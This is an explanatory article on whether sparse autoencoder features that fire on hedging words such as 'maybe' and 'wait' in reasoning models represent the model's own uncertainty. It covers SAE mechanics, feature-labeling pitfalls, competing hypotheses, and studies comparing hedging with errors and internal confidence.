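# Interpreting uncertainty representations in reasoning model activations

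## Reasoning traces, activations and sparse autoencoder features

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working at length before answering. This working is full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, want to know what happens inside a model when it produces these words. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into a sum of components called features. Some features are active mostly around expressions of doubt. They may represent the model's own uncertainty, but this pattern of activity is not enough to show that they do.

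In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, and labeled feature 61104 "uncertainty". They picked it from the features most active around a short list of reasoning words, and found that amplifying it raised the model's score on a mathematics exam. They define uncertainty by what appears in the text, as moments when the model "exhibits hesitation, doubts, and provisional thinking". Someone who sees only the label will probably assume that the feature is active when the model is unsure of its answer and inactive otherwise. For that to be true, the activation would have to rise with the model's doubt even where the wording is confident, and stay low where the wording is hesitant but the model is sure.

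### The trace and the residual stream

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. When Galichin and colleagues asked an eight-billion-parameter model to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, its trace began with "Okay, so I have this problem" and ran for about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) before arriving at (3, π/2). Developers train models to write such traces by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or by both. DeepSeek made the eight-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a Llama model on text from its much larger R1.

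A model can learn to repeat phrases out of habit. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, and its paper *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that more than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Readers wouldn't take that "Okay" as a sign of agreement. Some of the "wait"s and "maybe"s in traces could also be habits rather than signs of uncertainty.

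The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the model with feature 61104, this vector has 4,096 numbers, and Galichin and colleagues recorded it at layer 19, about 60% of the way through. Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A hedging feature is hard to interpret partly because the vector at the word "maybe" can hold the identity of the word, the fact that the passage is tentative, and an estimate of how likely the current answer is to be right, all added together.

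### How a sparse autoencoder splits the vector

The 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic.

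The SAE has two parts. Its encoder turns a residual stream vector $x$ into a list of feature activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$, written $W_{dec,i}$, belongs to one feature and gives that feature's direction in the residual stream. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation at that token. During training, the SAE adjusts its weights to minimize

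$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which increases with each activation at a rate set by $\lambda$. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to match.

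A residual stream with only two dimensions is enough to see the arithmetic. Take three dictionary directions of length one, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and set all biases to zero. Let the encoder's three rows be $(1, -0.75)$, $(-1.5, 1)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. For the input $x = (2.6, 0.8)$ the encoder computes 2.0, −3.1 and 1.0, and ReLU turns the −3.1 into zero. The activations are therefore 2, 0 and 1, and the decoder returns $2d_1 + d_3 = (2.6, 0.8)$, which is exactly the input. Other combinations were possible:

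| Activations of the three features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| 2.6, 0.8, 0 | (2.6, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 6.80 |
| 2.6, 0, 0 | (2.6, 0) | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 5.84 |

The top two rows reconstruct the input equally well, so their losses differ only in the penalty. With a heavy penalty, the bottom row has the lowest loss of the three, although it discards part of the vector. The SAE receives only vectors, with no record of whether the model was unsure when it produced them. Somebody labels $d_1$ "hedging" or "uncertainty" afterwards.

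Galichin and colleagues' SAE has 65,536 features, sixteen for every dimension of the residual stream. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from general chat data and half from R1's reasoning traces. On average, about 85 features are active per token, and together they explain 84.2% of the variance in the activations. The features don't capture the remaining 15.8%, so the residual stream could in principle contain a signal of the model's uncertainty that doesn't appear in any feature.

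### How people read a feature

Researchers usually start interpreting a feature by reading the text on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues ranked passages by activation, showed examples from the top 20, and shaded each token by how strongly the feature activated on it. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is active), and report that sensitivity was harder to measure. Top examples give evidence only about specificity, and only for strong activations.

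Hedging raises a further problem that the Golden Gate Bridge does not, because a feature could respond either to tentative phrasing or to the model's own doubt. Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for "expressions of uncertainty or conjecture" includes a passage in which a model answers that "It seems that Venus might actually be the hottest planet". Venus is the hottest planet, and a model could write that sentence without doubting it. Both kinds of feature could have this passage among their top examples.

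Researchers also look at which output words a feature promotes. In its last step, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each word in its vocabulary to give that word a score, or logit. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) multiplies the feature's direction by these output vectors directly, skipping the layers in between. In the toy example, if the output vector for "maybe" is (0.5, 0.1), each unit of activation along $d_1$ adds 0.5 to the score for "maybe". *Query Lens* also includes the feature's effects through the later layers, and obtains coherent lists of words for some features that had looked uninterpretable.

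Galichin and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence when they labeled features by hand, using the interface Bricken and colleagues designed. They accepted a feature if the relevant concept was reliably present when the feature was active, if it responded across various reasoning tasks, and if it affected output words that made sense for reasoning. Of 200 candidates, 46 passed, including feature 61104. These criteria are reasonable for a label about text, but none of them compares the activation with a measurement of how unsure the model was.

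They also tried an automatic method, varying each feature's strength while the model generated text and asking GPT-4o to describe the effect. The descriptions fell into ten groups, with names such as "Self-Correction, Backtracking" and "Numerical Accuracy, Validation". No group has uncertainty in its name. This may only reflect word choice, but it suggests that "uncertainty" is one of several descriptions that fit the evidence.

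Most automatic labels come from a simpler procedure, in which a researcher collects examples that activate the feature and asks a language model for a label that covers them (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*). The label depends heavily on what the labeling model is given. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older method labeled "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the strongest activation was the digit 8, so the feature was predicting an 8. The older method missed this because it concentrated on the activating token. A feature that is active just before the model writes "maybe" could be mislabeled for the same reason. Such mistakes are also hard to catch afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) points out that evaluations of labels typically look only at the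 highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

### A label on a public feature page

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features from many published SAEs, labels feature 90056 in a layer 15 SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, "uncertainty/hedging". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* page, the labeling model receives the feature's top activating tokens, with a window of 24 tokens around each, and is asked for a concise answer. One recent label from this method, "opinions, preferences, evaluations", appears beside a sample passage in which somebody writes "IMO". A labeler that goes from "IMO" to "opinions" is inferring a state of mind from wording, as is one that goes from "might" to "uncertainty".

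The other numbers on the page give the label little support. The feature is active on only 0.007% of tokens. Ordinary English uses "might", "maybe" and "perhaps" much more often than that, so the feature is almost certainly inactive on most hedging. Its largest effect on any output word is 0.07, and the words it promotes include the Chinese word for "possibility" but are mostly unrelated fragments, such as "iov" and "ease". The label could still be right, because a feature can respond to hedging without directly promoting hedging words, but the evidence for it is almost entirely a language model's reading of a few short passages.

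Features with similar labels can be quite different. Neuronpedia labels one feature in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B "phrases indicating uncertainty or ambiguity", and the words it promotes fit that label, with scores of 0.45 for " uncertainty", 0.35 for " uncertain" and 0.26 for " unsure". Two more features come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with feature 61104, but from a different set of SAEs. Neuronpedia labels one "phrases containing hedging language", but it promotes words only weakly, and most of them are meaningless. It labels the other "phrases describing a situation or event as uncertain", but the tokens that feature promotes most are opening square brackets. Even when the labeling method considers output words, the label may match them poorly. Neuronpedia labels a feature in Gemma-3-27B "hesitation and uncertainty", and its top promoted word is "idk", but words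 with no clear connection to doubt score almost as high.

"Hedging feature" is the safer name for a feature whose strongest activations fall on or near hedging words, because it describes where the feature is active and leaves open what it represents. In discussing their own features for lying and deception, Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies is different from lying.

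### Measures for testing a label

Going beyond labels means comparing activations with something measured separately, and a few standard quantities do most of that work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. Unlike an SAE, it is trained on activations labeled with known outcomes, such as whether the answer was right or wrong. It takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a bias, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. With weights (1, −0.5) and a bias of −1, the toy vector (2.6, 0.8) gives 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77.

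Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If a model puts 0.7 on one of four answers and 0.1 on each of the others, the entropy is 1.36 bits. It would be 0 if all the probability were on one answer and 2 if it were split evenly. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1, here 0.68. Galichin and colleagues also use normalized entropy, but they use it to measure how evenly a feature's activation is spread over their list of reasoning words, not how uncertain the model is.

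Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than one from the other. Suppose a feature's activations are 5 and 2 on two wrong answers, and 3 and 1 on two right ones. The wrong answer has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

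Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2}{s_{pooled}}, \qquad s_{pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

If a feature's mean activation is 3 on hedged passages and 2 on plain ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 2, then Cohen's *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank candidate reasoning features by *d* and check the ranking with AUROC. They note that a feature that mainly detects the token "wait" can score highly when reasoning traces are compared with other text, because the word is much more common in the traces.

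## What a feature that responds to hedging words could represent

A feature that is most active on words like "maybe" and "wait" is consistent with at least six hypotheses about what it represents. Some concern only the wording of the text, and one concerns the model's own uncertainty. They predict similar activations on most ordinary passages in a reasoning trace, so telling them apart requires unusual inputs.

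### Six hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that the feature is a word detector, meaning it is active because the model has just read a hedging word. Such a feature would be active on "maybe" even in the sentence 'The word "maybe" has five letters', which expresses no uncertainty.

A word predictor is active slightly earlier than a word detector, when the model is likely to write a hedging word next. In "I get 12. Hmm, maybe I dropped a sign", it would peak on "Hmm," instead of "maybe". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in two Gemma-2 models for both roles. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction promotes. Its output score measures how much more probable those promoted tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,". Few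 features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between mostly scored low on both. Feature 61104 is in this middle range, about 60% of the way through its Llama model. If Llama resembles Gemma here, the feature may be neither a plain word detector nor a plain word predictor, but the scores don't show what else it would be.

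A feature could also represent a style of thinking aloud. "Okay, so seven times eight, let me see, that's 56" sounds tentative, although almost any current model assigns the answer a high probability.

The feature could instead represent described doubt, meaning doubt that the text attributes to someone. "The witness was unsure whether the car was blue" describes the witness's doubt, and "I'm not sure this is right" in a reasoning trace describes the doubt of the trace's first-person narrator. Anyone can check whether a passage describes doubt by reading the transcript.

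Checking the model's own uncertainty requires running the model. Suppose it writes "The answer is 12" without hedging, but over twenty attempts at the same problem it answers 12 nine times, 15 seven times and 9 four times. The model is uncertain, although its text doesn't show it. A model can also routinely write "I'm not sure" and then give the same answer every time. Uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about the answer, since a model can assign similar probabilities to "maybe" and "perhaps" while being certain of its answer.

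Finally, the feature could be a recheck trigger, a state that makes the model go back over a step. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) quotes a distilled R1 model rechecking a correct equation: "Wait, 2023 is 7 multiplied by 17 squared, right?" The paper distinguishes reactive self-corrections, which follow a visible error such as a contradiction, from proactive ones, which don't. In four reasoning models, 65% to 78% of self-corrections were reactive. A contradiction could set off a recheck even in a model with no general doubt about its answer, so a recheck trigger need not track uncertainty. Proactive rechecks are harder to classify. On average, only 24.4% of them came in a chain of reasoning that had gone wrong, but the rest could still reflect uncertainty, because a model can be unsure of a correct step.

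### What each hypothesis predicts

Four inputs do most of the work of separating the hypotheses:

- A hedging word in a sure context: 'The word "maybe" has five letters.'
- Doubt without hedging words: "One method gives 12, the other gives 15, and both look right to me", from a model that is in fact undecided.
- Someone else's doubt: "The witness could not say which car stopped first", after the text has already stated that it was the red one. This wording avoids "unsure", which a word detector might respond to.
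- A hard problem before any hedge: the last token of a problem on which the model's answers vary, compared with the last token of an easy one.

| Hypothesis | Hedging word, sure context | Doubt without hedging words | Someone else's doubt | Hard problem, no hedge yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Word predictor | Inactive, unless the earlier text makes the word likely | Active only where a hedge is a likely next word | Inactive | Active only if the model is about to open with a hedge |
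| Thinking-aloud style | Inactive | Active, because of the style | Inactive | Same as for an easy problem |
| Described doubt | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The model's own uncertainty | Inactive | Active | Inactive | More active than for an easy problem |
| Recheck trigger | Inactive | Active if the model goes on to recheck | Inactive | Inactive until there is a step to recheck |

The hard problem is the most informative input, but a feature that responds to it might be responding to difficulty, or to a subject in which hard problems are common, rather than to the model's uncertainty. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about features found by comparing multiple-choice questions with high and low answer entropy. A better comparison would use problems that are similar in difficulty and subject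 but differ in how much the model's answers vary.

### Why top-activating examples cannot decide

In the passage "Hmm, maybe I dropped a sign. Let me check," the model predicts a hedging word, reads it, writes in a thinking-aloud style, describes doubt and starts a recheck, all within a few tokens. It may well be uncertain too. Such passages are common in reasoning traces, and all six hypotheses allow them among a feature's top examples. Inputs that would help distinguish the hypotheses, such as a sentence about the spelling of "maybe", are rare in traces and might never appear in a ranked list.

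Galichin and colleagues looked for features that were active in a window from two tokens before each reasoning word to three tokens after it, so their method can select both word detectors and word predictors. The examples they then read came from traces written by the full-sized R1. The smaller model that contains the features was processing expressions of hesitation written by R1, and may or may not have been unsure about the same steps.

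A feature's top examples also depend on which texts a researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model, whose top sentences suggested a different meaning in each of several datasets, though each set looked coherent by itself. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent the model's doubt when a researcher searches mathematics traces might seem to mark reported speech when they search court records.

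A description can fit a feature's activating examples and still be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Some features whose examples were easy to interpret were inactive on many of the new texts. A feature that seems to respond to tentative statements might respond only to a narrower pattern that a human reader would overlook.

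### What "genuine" should require

Ma and colleagues call a reasoning feature genuine only if it meets three criteria, which carry over to uncertainty with some changes.

To meet the specificity criterion, a feature must activate reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text. A test for uncertainty should compare two sets of reasoning traces, one where the model is measurably unsure and one where it is sure. If the test compared reasoning traces with ordinary prose, a feature that only tracks style would pass.

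They also exclude features that associated words alone can activate. By the same standard, inserting "maybe" or "I'm not sure" into a passage should not activate a feature that represents the model's uncertainty if the model remains sure.

The remaining criterion is stability under paraphrase, meaning that the activation should stay roughly the same when the wording changes but the reasoning doesn't. This is harder to apply to uncertainty. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that reasoning models have no uniform vocabulary for expressing uncertainty, and builds separate lists of hedging and verification words for each model. A paraphrase that removes only a standard list of hedges could miss the expressions a model uses most. Rewording can also change the uncertainty itself. When Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?",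 the models recovered about 15% of them. Researchers therefore need to measure the model's uncertainty again after each paraphrase.

None of the candidate features that Ma and colleagues put through their full procedure met all three criteria. Even a feature that met them would only have the right pattern of activity. Whether it represents uncertainty also depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

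*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it.

Information is the easiest to satisfy. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the mutual information between them is

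$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

This is how much knowing $h$ reduces the entropy of $Z$. Suppose a model is unsure at half the steps in a trace, which gives $H(Z) = 1$ bit, and a feature is active at half the steps. If the model is unsure at 80% of the steps where the feature is active and at 20% of the others, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, so the feature carries 0.28 bits. A feature that only detects hedging words could carry that much information if the model hedged more often when it was unsure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

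Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information about a property by removing that information from a vector and leaving the rest intact. If the output gets worse, the system was using what the edit removed. The rest must stay intact because one vector can carry information about several properties. In Harding's example, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". An edit meant to remove only the number of each noun might also disrupt BERT's parse of the sentence, and the resulting failure would look like evidence that BERT had relied on number. Setting a hedging feature to zero carries the same risk, since it removes any information the feature holds about words as well as any it holds about uncertainty.

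Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that information counts as a representation only if it supports robust behavior related to the thing represented across many situations, not just on one task. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a traveler does with the map depends on that information. For uncertainty, the relevant behavior would include rechecking a step, declining to answer and stating a lower confidence. A feature that only made "maybe" more likely, whatever the model's state, would fail this test.

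The idea of misrepresentation has to be adapted for uncertainty, because Harding writes about properties of the input, such as a word's part of speech, that have a correct label. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so the correct label has to come from a separate measurement. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that probing doesn't obviously extend to attitudes such as probabilities when there is no independent information about them. Answer entropy, which measures the spread of answers over repeated attempts, can provide that information. Correctness is the wrong label to use, because a feature that is inactive when the model is confidently wrong has represented the model's uncertainty accurately.

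A feature would misrepresent the model's uncertainty if it usually tracked that uncertainty but was strongly active on a problem the model answers the same way every time, and the model needlessly rechecked its work. Harding's test would be to lower the activation and see whether the recheck disappears. If the feature carried no information about uncertainty in the first place, it would fail to represent uncertainty rather than misrepresent it.

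Yetman doesn't require misrepresentation, arguing that accuracy and success don't always go together. A map that is accurate only about highways still works well for a driver who uses only highways. This is a fair objection to including misrepresentation in a definition, and Harding doesn't offer her criteria as necessary and sufficient either. Misrepresentation is still a useful test for hedging features, because errors help identify what a feature represents. Activating on "maybe" in a confident passage is an error if the feature represents uncertainty, but not if it represents the word. If the model then rechecks its work needlessly, that would suggest that later layers use the activation as a signal of doubt.

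### When a feature mixes word and state

A feature that responds to hedging words may represent both the word and a state of uncertainty. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning behind it, and there are reasons to expect such features.

One is the way SAEs learn. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features tends to merge things that occur together. The title refers to this merging, not to hedging words. In one toy example, a second direction appeared only when the first did, and in only 20% of those cases. An SAE with a single feature learned mostly the first direction, plus a component of the second about a quarter as large. When the second direction could also appear alone, as uncertainty can appear without a hedge, a strong enough sparsity penalty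 prevented the merging. But even the widest of the paper's SAEs trained on real language models, with 65,536 features, showed some merging. Feature 61104 comes from an SAE of the same width trained on a larger model.

Kim and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that uncertainty has no effect on later reasoning until the model puts it into words, because each new token depends only on the tokens before it. The hedge would then be part of how doubt works. This goes too far, since attention lets later positions read the vectors computed at earlier ones, so the model could pass doubt on without words. But their insertion experiment does show that expressing doubt can change the outcome, and a model could plausibly have one feature that represents both being unsure and saying so.

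A mixed verdict should state how much each part contributes. The way to find out is to vary the wording and the model's uncertainty separately. The mean activations below are invented for two imaginary features:

| Feature and state | No hedging word | Hedging word |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, model sure | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Feature A, model unsure | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Feature B, model sure | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature B, model unsure | 0.0 | 4.0 |

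Calling both feature A and feature B "mixed" would hide how differently they respond to uncertainty. A hedging word raises feature A's activation by 3.0 on average, and uncertainty raises it by 0.9, even when there is no hedge. Feature A is therefore mainly a hedging-word detector. For feature B, uncertainty doubles the activation on hedging words and has no effect on other words. Feature B could help distinguish hedges that reflect uncertainty from habitual ones, but it would miss uncertainty when there is no hedging word.

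Testing each feature as pass or fail, once for hedging words and once for uncertainty, would also give unstable results. Patel and colleagues sorted features in Llama-3.1-8B by whether they responded to uncertainty, to wrong answers or to both. When they compared the most and least uncertain quarters of the questions, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to wrong answers, and 102 to both. When they split all the questions at the median instead, the group that responded to both grew 4.6-fold, largely because features that had passed only one test now passed both. They studied uncertainty and error in multiple-choice answers, but a count of features that respond to both hedging words and uncertainty would depend on the cutoff in the same way.

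## Whether hedging words track the model's uncertainty

A feature that is active on hedging words reveals little about a model's uncertainty unless the hedging tracks that uncertainty. Studies that use only the text models write, or the probabilities they assign to words, tend to find that models hedge more where they are wrong or less confident. But the link is often weak, and some of it comes from hard problems, long traces and habits of style.

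Many of these studies compare hedging with correctness, because answer keys are easy to get. Correctness is an imperfect substitute for certainty, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and reasoning makes this more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without.

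### Hedges and wrong answers

*SELFDOUBT* predicts errors from a trace's hedge-to-verify ratio, on the idea that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. To get seed words, the researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. They kept a word if it appeared in at least three of a model's five lists, for at least three of the four models. They then used an embedding model, which turns words into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, to remove outliers and rank the rest. The top ten hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "perhaps", and the top ten verification words include "check" and "recheck". "Reportedly" is also among the hedges, although people often use it to pass on someone else's claim.

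The researchers then expanded the lists for each model. From 90 of the model's traces, they collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them, and gave each phrase $g$ a score:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{verify}) - \cos(g, c_{hedge})$$

Here $c_{verify}$ and $c_{hedge}$ are the average vectors of the two seed lists, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Phrases well above zero joined the model's verification list, and phrases well below zero joined its hedge list. The ratio for a trace with $h$ hedges and $v$ verification phrases is

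$$\mathrm{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 0.5. A trace without hedges always scores 0.

The researchers tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, for 21 runs in total. They also combined it with verbal confidence by standardizing both and adding them. One of the baselines, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures their spread.

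| Signal | Mean AUROC, all 21 runs | Mean AUROC, 12 runs with full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio plus verbal confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| Trace length plus verbal confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| Verbal confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 0.757 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 |

In the other nine runs, commercial models returned only summaries of their traces. Across all runs, the combined score was significantly better than semantic entropy (p = 0.001), but not significantly better than trace length plus verbal confidence (p = 0.15).

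The ratio clearly contains information about errors, but it doesn't measure hedging alone, since a trace can score low by hedging little or by checking a lot. Traces with no hedges are easier to interpret. They made up 1,384 of the 5,455 traces, and 96.1% of them were correct, compared with about 80% overall. Many may have been short answers to easy questions.

Hedging in final answers seems to be a weaker signal. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models that weren't asked to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, largely because three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Models didn't hedge much even when they had to guess what a question meant. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when prompts left out necessary context and 22.3% when prompts were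 complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

A count of hedging words can also include words that express someone else's doubt rather than the model's. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, collected 30,300 labels that four models gave to teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, each with a short explanation. Words like "might" and "could" made up a larger share of the explanations of wrong labels than of correct ones. As an example of leaking uncertainty, they quote an explanation in which the model wrote that a teacher was clarifying a student's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". But that "might" is part of the idea the teacher was restating, and the model could have been sure of its label. These explanations aren't reasoning traces, but traces can include other people's doubt too, because they also restate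 problems, and some problems describe people who are unsure.

### Hedges and internal confidence

Other studies compare hedges with confidence directly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average confidence that accompanies each hedge. For every sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and took the share that didn't contradict the sentence as the model's confidence in it. A hedge's "marker internal confidence" is the average over all $S$ sentences that contain it:

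$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}(s)$$

If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" is 0.7. A model could use "perhaps" differently from a person and still score well on this measure, as long as it used the word consistently.

The 13 models were only moderately consistent across the 11 datasets. A hedge's value differed from the confidence of new sentences by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 in other datasets. For most models, hedges ranked in roughly the same order from one dataset to the next, but Liu and Cohan also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, and much of the agreement came from these unhedged sentences. Without them, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for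 Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

For most models, whether they hedge is a better indicator of their confidence than which hedge they choose. A feature that responds to "maybe" but not to "perhaps" is probably tracking vocabulary. Liu and Cohan's evidence is limited because they studied short answers and told the models to hedge when uncertain. Models don't get that instruction when they produce ordinary reasoning traces.

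Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined the reasoning traces of seven models on five datasets. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded. Across steps, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with a confidence estimate from next-token probabilities, and 0.21 with one that also uses hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The correlation was lowest, at 0.16, with an estimate from resampling, in which the reasoning model continued ten times from the same point and a judge counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

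The 0.45 is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that next-token distributions tend to be spread out at "Wait" and "Alternatively", so a step containing these words will get a lower token-based confidence score even if the model is sure of its answer. Resampling comes closer to measuring the model's own uncertainty, although a step can vary across resamples even when the final answer doesn't.

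Output probabilities can predict errors without word counts. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) computed three kinds of uncertainty at each token: the entropy of the next-token distribution, the variance $p(1-p)$ for a chosen token with probability $p$, and an estimate of how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the model's weights. They did this for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gave six series. For each series, they recorded the early, middle and late averages, the slope, and how well a straight line fit. These 30 numbers make up the trace's uncertainty profile.

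In five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, a logistic regression on the profiles predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 0.52 to 0.80 on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.80. Average uncertainty was mostly higher in wrong traces, but the paper is inconsistent about how the shape of the decline differs between correct and wrong traces.

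Next-token uncertainty accounted for most of the predictive power, but some of it is unrelated to reasoning. In two traces that Grünefeld and colleagues examined closely, the largest peaks came at boundaries such as the "Final Answer" heading. A smaller peak came where the model settled on the wrong reading of "how much more likely", which led it to answer 200% instead of 25%. Their results show that a trace's probabilities contain early signs of error. They didn't compare the uncertainty profiles with hedging, so the results don't show whether hedging words appear in the same places.

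Hedging can also continue after a model has settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts the sentences in a trace that open with markers such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after that point. In three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after. A researcher who finds a feature active on a late "wait" therefore can't assume that the model is still undecided.

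### The epistemic verbalization account

Kim and colleagues claim, as part of a theory they call epistemic verbalization, that doubt has no effect until the model puts it into words. If this were true, a feature that tracked unwritten doubt would play no part in the model's reasoning, and researchers could concentrate on the words.

GPT-5 extracted the phrase that expressed doubt from each of 782 self-corrections that four reasoning models had made without a visible error. "Wait" co-occurred with expressed doubt in 73.0% of cases, "maybe" in 32.9%, "actually" in 12.4%, "check" in 10.5%, "hmm" in 8.3%, "perhaps" in 8.2%, "might" in 6.6%, "seems" in 3.3% and "alternatively" in 1.2%. The figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some phrases, such as "wait, maybe", contain more than one of these words.

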